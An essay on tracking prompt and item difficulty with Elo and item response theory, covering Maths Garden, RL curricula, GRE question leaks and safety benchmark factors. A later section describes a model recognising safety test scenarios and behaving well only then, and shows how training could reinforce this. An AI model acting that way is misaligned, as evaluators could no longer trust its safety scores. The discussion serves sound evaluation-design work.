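### Why the ratings drifted and spread apart

In the basic update, when a child's rating rises, the exercise's rating falls by the same amount. Children who are learning do better than their old ratings predict, so their ratings rise and the exercises' ratings fall. In one Maths Garden game, the average exercise rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years. Vermeiren and colleagues show the record of one child whose rating fell along with that average, as if the child had been getting worse at arithmetic.

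The drift didn't harm the choice of exercises for children who played regularly, because that choice depends only on the difference between the child's rating and the exercise's. But children who came back after a long break got exercises that were too hard. Suppose a child left with a rating of 1, and all the exercise ratings then fell by 2. When the child returns, the program selects an exercise now rated −0.1 to give a 75 percent chance of success. That exercise would have been rated 1.9 on the old scale, so the child's real chance is only 29 percent.

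The developers stopped the drift in 2011 by changing exercise ratings only in pairs. When a child does better than expected on one exercise and worse than expected on the next, or the reverse, within one session, the program lowers one rating and raises the other by the same amount, so the average rating stays the same. In the example above, a correct answer followed by a wrong one on a similar exercise would call for changes of −0.075 and +0.225, so the program would lower the first rating and raise the second by the average size, 0.15. Only about 35 percent of answers now change an exercise's rating, but the sites collect about a million answers a day.

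Ratings can spread apart even when their average is held fixed. In *Keeping Elo alive*, Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2025) simulated 1,000 learners whose abilities never changed, each giving 1,000 answers to items from a pool of 200. They either fixed the item difficulties at their true values or updated them after each answer, and they chose items either at random or to suit the learner. The ratings settled in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, which both updated the difficulties and matched items to learners, high ratings kept rising and low ones kept falling. The spread grew fastest with a large K and with a target pass rate of 50 percent.

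The ratings spread out because the program chooses items by ratings that contain errors. A strong learner gets items with high ratings, some of which are too high. Those items are easier than their ratings imply, so the learner does better than expected and gains too many points. Hard items also tend to go to learners whose ratings are too high, which keeps the items' ratings high. The spreading stopped when Bolsinova and colleagues chose items by true ability and difficulty, which are known only in a simulation.

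The effect seems small in practice. Bolsinova and colleagues cite data in which the standard deviation of ability ratings grew by about 3 percent in four years. They suspect this is because K for items is often very small, which keeps their difficulties almost fixed. In Maths Garden, the minimum K is 0.2 for children and 0.001 for items.

### Urnings and parallel ratings

In *Tracking with (Un)Certainty*, Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020) tried a rating method called urnings as a different fix for Maths Garden. Each child and each exercise has an urn of green and red marbles. The share of green marbles represents the child's ability or the exercise's difficulty.

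To predict an answer, the program draws one marble from each urn and repeats this until the colours differ. If the green marble came from the child's urn, it predicts a pass. Otherwise, it predicts a fail. If the child's urn is three-quarters green and the exercise's urn is half green, the predicted chance of a pass is 75 percent. The Rasch model gives exactly the same chances.

If the child's answer matches the prediction, nothing changes. If the program predicted a fail and the child passed, a green marble replaces a red one in the child's urn and a red marble replaces a green one in the exercise's urn. In Hofman and colleagues' simulation, learners' urns held 60 marbles and exercises' urns held 200, so a wrong prediction changed a learner's rating more than an exercise's.

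Before making the exchange final, the program compares how likely it would be to pair this child with this exercise before and after the exchange. If the pairing would be half as likely afterwards, the program accepts only about half of such exchanges. This step removes the distortion caused by choosing exercises by their ratings. The method also gives each rating a known margin of error, which Elo ratings lack. In the simulation, 95.2 percent of learners' ratings fell within their 95 percent margins.

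Bolsinova and colleagues propose a simpler repair that keeps the Elo formula but gives every learner and item two parallel ratings. Odd-numbered answers update one rating and even-numbered answers update the other. The program always chooses items using the rating it is not about to update, so an error in a rating doesn't affect the choice of items used to update that same rating. Both repairs stopped the spreading in simulations, although the parallel ratings kept a small bias that urnings avoided. Both needed about five times as many answers to settle as Elo ratings with randomly chosen items. That is a long wait if the learner is improving, and this comparison simulated only learners who weren't improving.

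### What a rising pass rate cannot show

The exercise ratings in Maths Garden could fall because the Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. If someone added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the model would predict the same answers as before. Answers alone therefore can't fix the zero point of the scale, which statisticians call an identification problem. Updating exercises in pairs fixes the zero point by convention, because it keeps the average difficulty constant. If all the exercises became easier, for example because pupils were sharing answers, the ratings would show a gain in ability instead.

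Training prompts have the same problem. Suppose a model passes a prompt half the time when the trainer calibrates the prompt, and the model's ability then rises by 1.5. With discrimination at 1, its pass rate rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 percent. The pass rate would also be 82 percent if the model's ability had stayed the same and the prompt's difficulty had fallen by 1.5, perhaps because the model had memorized the answer or the grader had become more lenient.

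A trainer can choose the next prompt without knowing which of these happened. The prompt's pass rate is no longer 50 percent, and a trainer who relies on the old figure will miss the target because of calibration drift, the growing error in old estimates. The model now passes 50 percent of the time on prompts that it passed only 18 percent of the time at calibration.

The cause does matter to a trainer who wants to report that the model has improved. Testers separate the two explanations with anchor items, which they keep unchanged so that the scale stays fixed. A trainer has to keep them out of training as well. Suppose the model also passed a set of anchor prompts half the time at the start:

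| Anchor pass rate now | Change in ability | Change in the training prompt's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | +1.5 | none |
| 73% | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | none | −1.5 |

Once the trainer adds the anchors to the training pool, the model can memorize them too, so a pass rate of 82 percent on them could again reflect either ability or memorization. Training on close paraphrases of the anchors causes the same problem.

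Anchors can fail even when their wording stays the same. This happened in 1986 in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of what pupils know. Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have dropped implausibly far in two years. The assessment had reused reading questions from 1984 but placed them in different booklets and changed their order and timing. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated for the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment. Comparable groups of pupils took the old and new versions in 1988, and their results showed that the changes to the test explained much of the drop.

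For a language model, the equivalent of the booklet includes the system prompt, the limit on answer length and the grader. Switching to a newer judge model halfway through a run may change the difficulty of every item, including the anchors.

### Three ways to track difficulty during training

Developers of training methods have mostly dealt with the easier half of the problem, keeping pass rates current enough to choose prompts. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaRFT, which fixes the difficulty labels in advance and moves the target difficulty. *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoPPS, which keeps a running estimate for each prompt. Some of the MoPPS researchers later replaced the separate estimates with a single predictor, GPS,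 in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*.

| Method | What it stores | What changes during training | Average score | With random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRFT | A fixed difficulty label for each problem | One target difficulty | 41.1% | 37.2% |
| MoPPS | An estimated pass rate for each problem | The estimates for problems just used | 51.8% | 48.6% |
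| GPS | One small network for all problems | The network, after every step | 56.5% | 54.9% |

The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 billion parameters. The training problems differ from row to row, and AdaRFT's starting model differs from the other two, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

To label the problems for AdaRFT, Shi and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempt each of them 128 times. The difficulty of a problem is the percentage of failures. They used these labels to train two other models. The target difficulty, T, starts at 0, and each training step uses the 1,024 problems closest to it. The target then moves according to the share of correct answers, R:

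T_new = T + 50 · tanh(2(R − 0.5))

The function tanh is nearly a straight line for small values and levels off for large ones, which prevents big jumps in the target. The target rises by 19 points if the model gets 70 percent of a batch right, and doesn't change if it gets 50 percent right.

This is close to an Elo update in which only the learner's rating moves, so the ratings can't inflate each other. AdaRFT also beat simpler schemes. Shi and colleagues tried a filter that dropped problems with a pass rate of at most 10 or at least 90 percent before training and never measured the pass rates again. Across two models and three mixtures of problems, the filter's final scores ranged from 0.3 points below ordinary training to 1.2 points above it, while AdaRFT's were 0.7 to 3.9 points above it. A schedule that raised the difficulty at a constant pace also scored lower than AdaRFT every time.

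Shi and colleagues defend fixed labels on the ground that an olympiad problem is inherently harder than a grade-school one, whoever is solving it. This is plausible for problems that far apart, but a single moving target also requires problems to stay in the same order of difficulty as the model improves, and differences in discrimination can reverse that order. Suppose a model passes one prompt with a discrimination of 0.5 half the time, and another with a discrimination of 2 27 percent of the time. After its ability rises by 1.5, it passes the first 68 percent of the time and the second 88 percent, but the second is still labeled as harder.

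The idea of inherent difficulty fits refusals even less well, because when pass rates on harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes move in opposite directions, no single target can track both.

MoPPS drops the assumption of a common order. For each prompt it keeps two numbers, u for passes and v for fails, both starting at 1. After a group of rollouts on that prompt, it updates them:

u_new = λu + (1 − λ) + number of passes

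v_new = λv + (1 − λ) + number of fails

The estimated pass rate is u / (u + v), and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the old evidence still counts. With λ at 0.5 and u and v both starting at 1, if the model passes a prompt four times in eight, both rise to 5 and the estimate is 50 percent. If it passes seven of the next eight, u becomes 10 and v becomes 4, and the estimate rises to 71 percent, compared with 67 percent without the discount.

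To pick a batch, the program draws a random pass rate for each prompt from the range that u and v make plausible, then takes the prompts whose draws are nearest to 50 percent. A prompt with little evidence has a wide range, so the program sometimes picks it.

Qu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of these estimates, assuming that pass rates change slowly. The limit is too loose to be very useful, because when applied step after step it settles above one half, and always guessing 50 percent would never produce an error that large. Their experiments are better evidence. The estimates had a rank correlation of more than 0.5 with measured pass rates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored almost as well when trained with MoPPS as with a method that measures pass rates directly and discards unsuitable prompts. MoPPS used 0.7 million rollouts, compared with 2.9 million for the other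 method.

They also ran a version that measured all the prompts before training and never updated the estimates. It did reasonably well early on, but accuracy fell later in the run as the estimates lost their correlation with the true pass rates, which is direct evidence of calibration drift. AdaRFT's labels also date from before training, but its target difficulty changes during training, whereas this version kept selecting prompts that the original model had passed half the time.

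A remaining weakness of MoPPS is that it discounts old evidence about a prompt only when it uses that prompt again. If a prompt goes unused for 200 steps, its estimate and the uncertainty around it stay the same, even though the model has changed. The first version of Maths Garden handled this better by raising the uncertainty about a child's ability with each day of absence.

GPS tackles the problem by sharing evidence between prompts. A small network summarizes the results of recent training steps in a set of hidden variables. It then uses these variables and a numerical representation of a prompt's text to predict the prompt's pass rate. If the model has improved on related prompts, the prediction can rise for a prompt it hasn't seen for a long time, or has never seen. The hidden variables serve a similar purpose to θ in a test, where one estimate of ability yields a prediction for every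 item in the bank.

In a direct comparison on 40,300 competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5 percent with GPS and 55.4 percent with MoPPS. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4 percent with GPS and 65.9 percent with MoPPS. MoPPS beat random selection by only about half a point here, compared with around three points in its developers' own tests. The larger pool may be one reason, since each prompt comes up less often. GPS's lead probably comes only partly from better predictions, because GPS also favours prompts that differ from one another and from those in the previous batch. On a number puzzle, removing that preference lowered performance substantially.

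Sharing evidence between similar prompts could cause errors on safety prompts. A question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person use similar words but require opposite responses. A predictor that relies on text similarity might treat progress on the harmful request as progress on the harmless one. None of the three groups tested such prompts.

### Whether calibration survives translation

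Many developers train models in several languages and would save work if they could calibrate prompts once and translate them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether item parameters carry over between languages. They gave about 100 language models the same grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in seven. They fitted item response models separately for each language.

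The ranking of the mathematics problems by difficulty carried over moderately well across languages, scoring 0.53 on an index of agreement from 0 to 1, but the ranking by discrimination scored only 0.19. Rankings were more similar between related languages. For difficulty, the rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Random error doesn't seem to explain the low agreement on discrimination, because estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language.

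Results from Dhar and colleagues complicate the case for using discrimination to choose items. They selected the most informative half of the questions and checked whether it ranked models in the same order as the full benchmark. On MMLU, the half chosen with the Rasch model, which ignores discrimination, reproduced the order perfectly in the typical case, even for models left out of the calibration. Including discrimination lowered the correlation to 0.83. On the mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.97 with the Rasch model and 0.95 with discrimination included. Highly discriminating items are more informative in theory, but this advantage depends on estimates that are harder to get right and less likely to hold elsewhere.

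Dhar and colleagues also looked for individual questions that had become easier or harder in translation. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, and they measured the other questions against these. They found that the instability came from particular questions and did not affect a whole language evenly, so a developer could screen a translated set and recalibrate the questions that had shifted. The method can't detect a change that affects all the anchors equally. If translation into Swahili made every anchor harder by the same amount, the results would look as if the models were worse at mathematics in Swahili.

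## The computerized GRE and the overuse of its best questions

When test-takers share answers, items become easier even though nobody's ability has risen. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which US graduate schools use in admissions, had this problem twice after it became adaptive. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the non-profit that runs the exam, introduced the adaptive version in November 1993.

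### What Kaplan's staff remembered

ETS gave the paper GRE four times a year, with new questions each time, but it gave the computer version almost every day and reused the questions. In 1994, clients of Kaplan, a company that coaches students for exams, said they had heard that lists of those questions were available. Kaplan sent about 20 employees to each take the test once and remember as much as they could. Together they collected 70 to 80 percent of the questions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994).

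This took less memorization than it might seem. If the program had used all its questions equally often, 20 people could have collected three quarters of the pool by each remembering only about 7 percent of it.

Court papers later showed how weak the protection had been. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, an advocacy group critical of ETS, summarizes them. ETS had used a single pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994, then a second one until Kaplan came forward. A year before the launch, two of its test developers had written that they feared groups would memorize parts of the pool and combine them. Another had written that no amount of exposure control could rule this out. Nancy Cole, then president of ETS, said in a deposition that she was concerned about how few people had been needed and how much their tests had overlapped.

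ETS said it had no evidence that students had used the technique (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). ETS halted the computer test for the last week of December, promised to show each question to a smaller share of students, and sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Later versions were to have more pools and hundreds of additional questions (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, 1995). Kaplan settled in January 1998, paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, 1998). Viadero puts the number of test-takers at 22.

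### The return to paper in 2002

The second leak was real, with test-takers in East Asia memorizing live questions and posting them, with answers, on Chinese and Korean websites. In August 2002, ETS announced that it would suspend the computer GRE in China (including Hong Kong), Taiwan and Korea from 1 October. Candidates there would take paper tests on 23 November 2002 and 15 March 2003, and ETS would use each paper test only once. CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002), a notice on the website of China's education and research network, reproduces the announcement.

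Graduate deans had complained that some applicants with high scores knew little English. ETS then compared score changes in more than 40 countries and found a suspicious rise in only a few places, including China and Korea. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that the average had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. Government Technology reported that only verbal scores had jumped. If seeing the questions in advance added 200 points to a score, half of China's test-takers would have seen them.

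About 55,000 people a year took the GRE in the affected places. Those who had not cheated were also harmed, because admissions officers couldn't tell their scores from the cheaters' scores.

A one-day GRE taken entirely on computer returned to these places in August 2011, as Yun (2011) reported in *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test*. The revised exam let people skip questions and change answers within a section, which most adaptive tests of the earlier kind forbid because each answer determines the next question.

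### Why a large pool is small in practice

Always choosing the most informative question concentrates the test on a few questions. If everyone starts from the same ability estimate, everyone gets the same first question. The second is one of two, depending on whether the first answer was right or wrong, and the third is one of at most four. Everyone's first five questions therefore come from a set of at most 31, even if the pool holds thousands.

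High discrimination concentrates the choice on even fewer items. An item with a discrimination of 2 is more informative than any item with a discrimination of 1 for anyone whose ability is within about 1.3 units of its difficulty. If abilities follow the usual bell curve and that item has average difficulty, this range includes about four people in five.

Operational tests showed the same concentration. In *CATs* (2000), Wainer, then a researcher at ETS, reports that 15 to 20 percent of a pool commonly supplied more than half of the items given. Simulations show the same pattern. In *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (2018), Han simulated 2,000 test-takers who each answered 20 items from a pool of 400. With no exposure control, more than half of the pool went unused, and the most discriminating items were given far too often.

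Writing more questions does little to make the test more secure, because the algorithm rarely selects new questions of ordinary quality and overuses new ones of high quality. In *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law* (2000), Wainer found that with the exposure controls of the time, a pool had to grow exponentially for its security to grow linearly.

The popular items also do the most damage when they leak. In the earlier three-item example, passing the sharp item raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.75, while passing the matched item raises it only to about 0.40. The scoring formula counts a pass on the sharp item as strong evidence of ability even if the test-taker read the answer online the night before. The program also keeps using the item after it leaks, because the difficulty and discrimination on file date from before the leak.

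### Random choice among the best few

The simplest remedy is to choose at random from the few most informative items instead of always taking the best one. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes two versions. In the 5-4-3-2-1 method, the program picks the first item from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on, so that from the fifth item onward it always takes the best. The "randomesque" method draws from a group of the same size throughout the test.

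With a group of five, the first item's exposure rate falls from 100 percent to 20. The test loses little precision, because the fifth-best item in a good pool is nearly as informative as the best. In Han's simulation, the standard errors hardly changed, but the most popular items still came up too often because they were among the best five for most people. Georgiadou and colleagues cite simulations of tests with partial credit in which groups of six worked well but groups of three did not.

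A variant uses the most randomness at the start, when the ability estimate is poor and the "best" item may not be best at all. The design in *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, written for the international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills, ranks items by

w = (1 − s)R + sI

I is the item's information, and R is a random number between zero and the highest information available. The number s rises from 0 at the beginning of the test towards 1 at the end, so the random number gradually counts for less and the item's information for more.

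### A cap on each item

The Sympson–Hetter method, from 1985, sets a maximum exposure rate, usually between 20 and 30 percent. It separates selecting an item from giving it. Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp, in *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing*, set out the calculation, which runs like this:

1. Simulate the test on many artificial test-takers and record how often the program selects each item.
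2. Give every item a probability k. If the program selects the item no more often than the cap allows, k is 1. Otherwise, k is the cap divided by the selection rate.
3. In the real test, draw a random number between 0 and 1 whenever the program selects an item. If the number is below k, give the item. If not, set the item aside for this person and consider the next best.
4. Repeat the simulation with the new probabilities until the exposure rates settle.

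Suppose the program selects an item for 60 percent of test-takers and the cap is 20 percent. Then k is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Out of 300 people, the program selects the item for 180 and gives it to about 60 of them, which is 20 percent of the whole group.

The other 120 people move on to their next-best item, which is why the simulation has to be repeated. If that item is the same for all of them, and the program previously selected it for 15 percent of people, its selection rate could rise to 55 percent. It then needs a k of about 0.36, and some people move on to a third item. Ten to twelve rounds of simulation may be enough.

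Each probability depends on the whole pool and on the abilities of the people taking the test, so removing one faulty item means recalculating all the probabilities. In principle, a leak also requires this, because test-takers who know some answers get higher ability estimates and the program then selects different items for them.

Newer methods avoid the simulations by counting exposures while the test is in use. One blocks an item while its exposure rate is at or above the cap. With a 25 percent cap, a very popular item ends up going to every fourth test-taker, a pattern that people taking the exam one after another could exploit. Another, item eligibility, adjusts the probabilities after each test-taker and keeps an element of chance. Barrada and colleagues recommend item eligibility after comparing these two methods with Sympson–Hetter on simulated 25-item tests from banks of 500 items.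 All three estimated ability with practically the same error, but Sympson–Hetter was the worst at keeping exposure rates within the cap.

A cap lowers precision compared with no control, since it replaces some of the best items with weaker ones. A test that loses 10 percent of its information has a standard error about 5 percent larger. A cap also doesn't bring neglected items into use. Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, found that Sympson–Hetter, random choice among the best few items, and no control at all each used about 52 percent or less of a large bank.

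A very hard item that only 15 percent of test-takers see meets an overall cap of 20 percent, even though those 15 percent may include almost everyone of high ability. Stricter methods therefore apply the cap separately at each level of ability. When Han did this for six ability groups, standard errors rose sharply for people more than 1.5 units from the average, because the pool had few items suited to them and the cap forced the program to use unsuitable ones.

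### Saving the sharpest items for last

Hua-Hua Chang and Zhiliang Ying proposed a different approach in 1999. They noted that highly discriminating items are wasted early in a test, when the ability estimate may be far off. Suppose the program estimates an ability of 0 and therefore picks an item of difficulty 0, but the true ability is 1.5. An item with a discrimination of 2 then provides 0.18 units of information, and one with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.15. If the estimate had been right, the first item would have provided four times as much information as the second. If the true ability is 2, the second item provides more information than the first.

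Their method, a-stratification, sorts the pool by discrimination and divides it into layers. For a nine-item test from a pool of 90, the program might take the first three items from the 30 least discriminating, the next three from the middle 30 and the last three from the 30 most discriminating. Within each layer, it picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability, regardless of discrimination.

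In real pools, discriminating items also tend to be harder, so the last layer may have too few easy ones. The usual fix is to sort the items by difficulty, cut the list into small blocks, and put the least discriminating item of each block in the first layer, the next in the second, and so on. *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, by Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, reports simulations in which this blocking removed about three quarters of the unevenness in item use when difficulty and discrimination were correlated. It also lowered the typical error slightly, from 0.302 to 0.291.

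Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, measured the drawbacks of stratification. They simulated 50,000 test-takers and a pool of 360 items. Each test lasted at least 32 items and ended when the standard error fell to 0.2 or the test-taker had answered 48 items.

| Selection rule | Average length | Typical error | Items never used | Average overlap between two tests |
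|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative item | 33.7 | 0.204 | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Stratified | 41.1 | 0.210 | 20.3% | 31.1% |
| Stratified, with random choice and two parallel drafts of the test | 42.5 | 0.211 | 5.0% | 21.4% |

The tests could run longer to make up for weaker items, so the main drawback was added length. Stratification alone made tests 22 percent longer and barely reduced the overlap between them. The share of items that more than 30 percent of test-takers saw rose from 10.3 to 12.5 percent. Adding randomness and drawing from two drafts with no unused items in common lengthened tests by little more than one further item and produced most of the gain in security.

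### Repeated prompts in training

Difficulty matching also tends to reuse a small part of the pool. Suppose a trainer has 10,000 prompts and uses 500 in each step. With random selection, each prompt comes up about five times in 100 steps. If the trainer draws only from 2,000 prompts with pass rates near the target, each comes up about 25 times. At eight rollouts per use, the model answers each of those prompts about 200 times instead of 40. In practice, the repetition is less extreme because pass rates move toward or away from the target as the model improves, but the prompts that stay near it longest are repeated most.

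In testing, an overall exposure rate would hide the overuse of an item at one ability level, because items mostly go to people whose ability matches their difficulty. Training has only one test-taker, the model, so the exposure rate that matters is always the one at its current ability. That rate can be very high for a prompt that rarely comes up over the whole run.

The selection methods from the previous section differ in how often they reuse the same problems. When a model gets exactly half of a batch right, AdaRFT keeps its target difficulty unchanged and selects almost the same problems again, like an adaptive test that always gives the most informative item.

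MoPPS does something like the randomesque method, because its choice of prompts depends on random draws. Suppose the model keeps passing a prompt half the time. With the discount λ at 0.5 and eight rollouts per use, the prompt's records settle at u = v = 9. Its draws then have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so other prompts often get draws closer to 50 percent and are chosen instead. GPS goes further by favouring prompts that differ from the previous batch.

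A trainer who keeps measuring pass rates will also stop choosing a prompt once the model has memorized its answer, because the pass rate on that prompt approaches 100 percent. The GRE program lacked this safeguard. It relied on old difficulty estimates and kept using leaked questions. But the trainer drops the prompt only after the model has memorized the answer, and the training records will show the prompt as mastered. If the model later forgets the answer, the trainer will start choosing the prompt again, and the model can memorize the answer again.

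Han notes that adaptive learning tools, unlike high-stakes exams, don't need exposure control. Model training differs from these tools, even though its purpose is also learning. A pupil practising at home has little to gain from remembering an answer without understanding it, but reinforcement learning rewards a remembered answer exactly as much as a reasoned one. Clay and colleagues' film quotation shows that rewards alone can fix a particular string of words in a model if the model already produces it occasionally. On a prompt with a pass rate of one half, the model already produces passing answers, so rewards could fix one of them in the same way.

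How much harm repeating a prompt does depends on what the prompt is for. A developer may be content for a model to memorize that it should refuse one specific, well-known harmful request. Repetition becomes a problem when the prompt stands for a wider class of requests, because the model can learn to refuse the exact wording and still comply with the same request in other words. Refusal prompts may be especially prone to this because the model only has to memorize whether to refuse or comply, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem is a particular number. A trainer can look for the effect by checking whether the model has improved much more on practised prompts than on anchor items.

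Limiting repetition should do less harm in training than in testing, because under GRPO in its usual form a prompt with a pass rate of 70 percent is nearly as useful as one at 50. In a test, replacing an item that the examinee has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly with an equally discriminating one at 70 percent would lose 16 percent of the information. If pass rates were spread evenly across the pool, choosing prompts between 30 and 70 percent instead of between 45 and 55 would make four times as many available, so each would come up a quarter as often.

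The original Sympson–Hetter method would be hard to use in alignment training, because its probabilities are set for a stable range of abilities and the model's ability keeps changing. It is easier to track uses during the run and set each prompt aside for a number of steps after using it. This creates a regular pattern, which would be a weakness in an exam because neighbouring candidates can talk to each other, but that can't happen in a training run.

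### When the scenario itself is familiar

For safety prompts, limiting how often each prompt is used may not limit how often the model sees the same situation. A developer can write 200 prompts in which an assistant finds evidence of fraud in a company's email. If each has a 5 percent chance of being in a given batch, a batch will contain ten of them on average, and almost every batch will contain at least one. The model may learn to recognize the situation as one in which somebody is grading it, even if it never memorizes an individual prompt.

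This is the closest counterpart to a leaked GRE question, which gives away the answer to anyone who recognizes it. Recognizing a safety test gives away which behaviour will pass, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can then show that behaviour without having the tendency the test is meant to measure.

A small calculation shows how far scores could mislead. Let r be the share of test scenarios that the model recognizes, and q its pass rate on the ones it doesn't. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, its score is

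r + (1 − r)q

With q at 70 percent, the score is 76 percent if the model recognizes a fifth of the scenarios and 94 percent if it recognizes four fifths, even though it behaves the same in both cases when it sees no sign of a test.

Difficulty matching could strengthen a model's tendency to recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes that a prompt is a test in 37.5 percent of rollouts and passes all of those, but passes only 20 percent of the rest. The overall pass rate is 50 percent, so the filter rates the prompt as ideal. Three quarters of the passing rollouts involve recognition, and none of the failing ones do. Training then makes the passing answers more probable, including whatever reasoning led the model to conclude that this was a test. A trainer looking only at the pass rate would see the model steadily improving on the prompt.

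Test developers faced a version of this problem with reading passages, which several questions may share. Georgiadou and colleagues explain that in 1993 Martha Stocking, a researcher at ETS, extended the Sympson–Hetter method to also limit the exposure of blocks of items and the material they refer to. A trainer could likewise count how often each type of scenario appears, whatever the wording. Deciding what counts as the same type is hard, because the model may pick up on a feature the trainer never thought of, such as tidy file names or a conveniently placed secret.

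ETS's remedy of retiring each paper test after one use would only partly help with training prompts, because a new prompt built on an old plot is still familiar. Replacing the plots too means writing far more material, which is why developers are interested in generating it automatically.

The way ETS discovered the 2002 leak may be more useful. Deans could not tell from the exam alone which candidates had learned English, but they could compare the scores with how those students spoke and wrote. A developer could likewise compare a model's test scores with its behaviour on similar decisions in ordinary use, where nothing marks the situation as a test. ETS also looked for places where scores had risen when scores elsewhere had not, and a developer could check whether a model's scores have risen only on the kinds of scenario used in training. That pattern would not prove that the model recognised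 the scenarios, since it might have learned to handle those situations well and others not at all. To find out which, the developer could keep the decision the same and change the setting, the names and the format. A model that has learned how to handle the decision should still pass, while one that relied on familiar details should do worse.

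## What eight safety benchmarks measure across 192 models

A safety score can mislead even when the model has never seen the test and doesn't recognize it as one, because a single number may combine traits that don't rise together. To find out how many traits safety benchmarks measure, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models on eight benchmarks containing 5,255 items. The models came from more than 30 developers and ranged from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters. Models answered each item once, and the researchers graded the answers by each benchmark's prescribed method. They dropped items that no model answered or on which every model got the same grade, which left 5,067.

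| Benchmark | What it tests | Grader | Items | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
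| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Automatic text scorer | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | 200 | Contextual harm |

### From eight abilities to three factors

The last column of the table comes from a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among many measurements. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran the factor analysis on the 134 language models that had a valid grade on every item. If all eight benchmarks measured one general trait of "safety", a model that did well on one would tend to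 do well on the others.

A single factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32. Researchers usually call a fit close only if this index is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69 percent of the variance and three explained 77 percent. On a second index of fit, where the usual threshold is 0.95, three factors scored 0.97 and two scored 0.88. But no solution achieved a close fit on the first index, and one of the two standard checks on the number of factors indicated two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat two traits as well established and the third as additional structure with weaker support. An analysis of the individual items gave similar results. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit, adding a third improved them by a little under half as much, and adding a fourth helped only slightly.

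The first factor is refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely duplicate each other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This pattern allows exceptions, since even a correlation of −0.77 accounts for only 59 percent of the variance.

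The truthfulness and strictness factors are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Do-Not-Answer belongs to the truthfulness factor even though it consists of harmful requests, so a benchmark's description can be a poor guide to what it measures.

The third factor, contextual harm, needs more caution. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that use string matching. Models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.58, but some of that correlation could come from the grading method, because a model that tends to phrase its refusals in the words being matched would score well on both. Grading the same answers with a language model would help show whether it does.

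### What an average hides

Multidimensional item response theory extends the two-parameter model to items that depend on several traits at once:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Each θ is one trait, and each a is the item's discrimination on that trait. d sets how easy the item is overall, and σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve of the two-parameter model. With one trait, the formula reduces to σ(a(θ − b)), where d = −ab. Because the terms are added, a high value on one trait can make up for a low value on another. When a discrimination is negative, more of that trait lowers the chance of a pass.

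Suppose a model with strictness s handles harmful prompts well with probability σ(1.5s) and harmless ones well with probability σ(−1.2(s − 1)).

| Strictness, s | Harmful prompts handled well | Harmless prompts handled well | Average | One of each, both handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32% | 86% | 59% | 28% |
| 0 | 50% | 77% | 63% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 65% | 66% | 44% |
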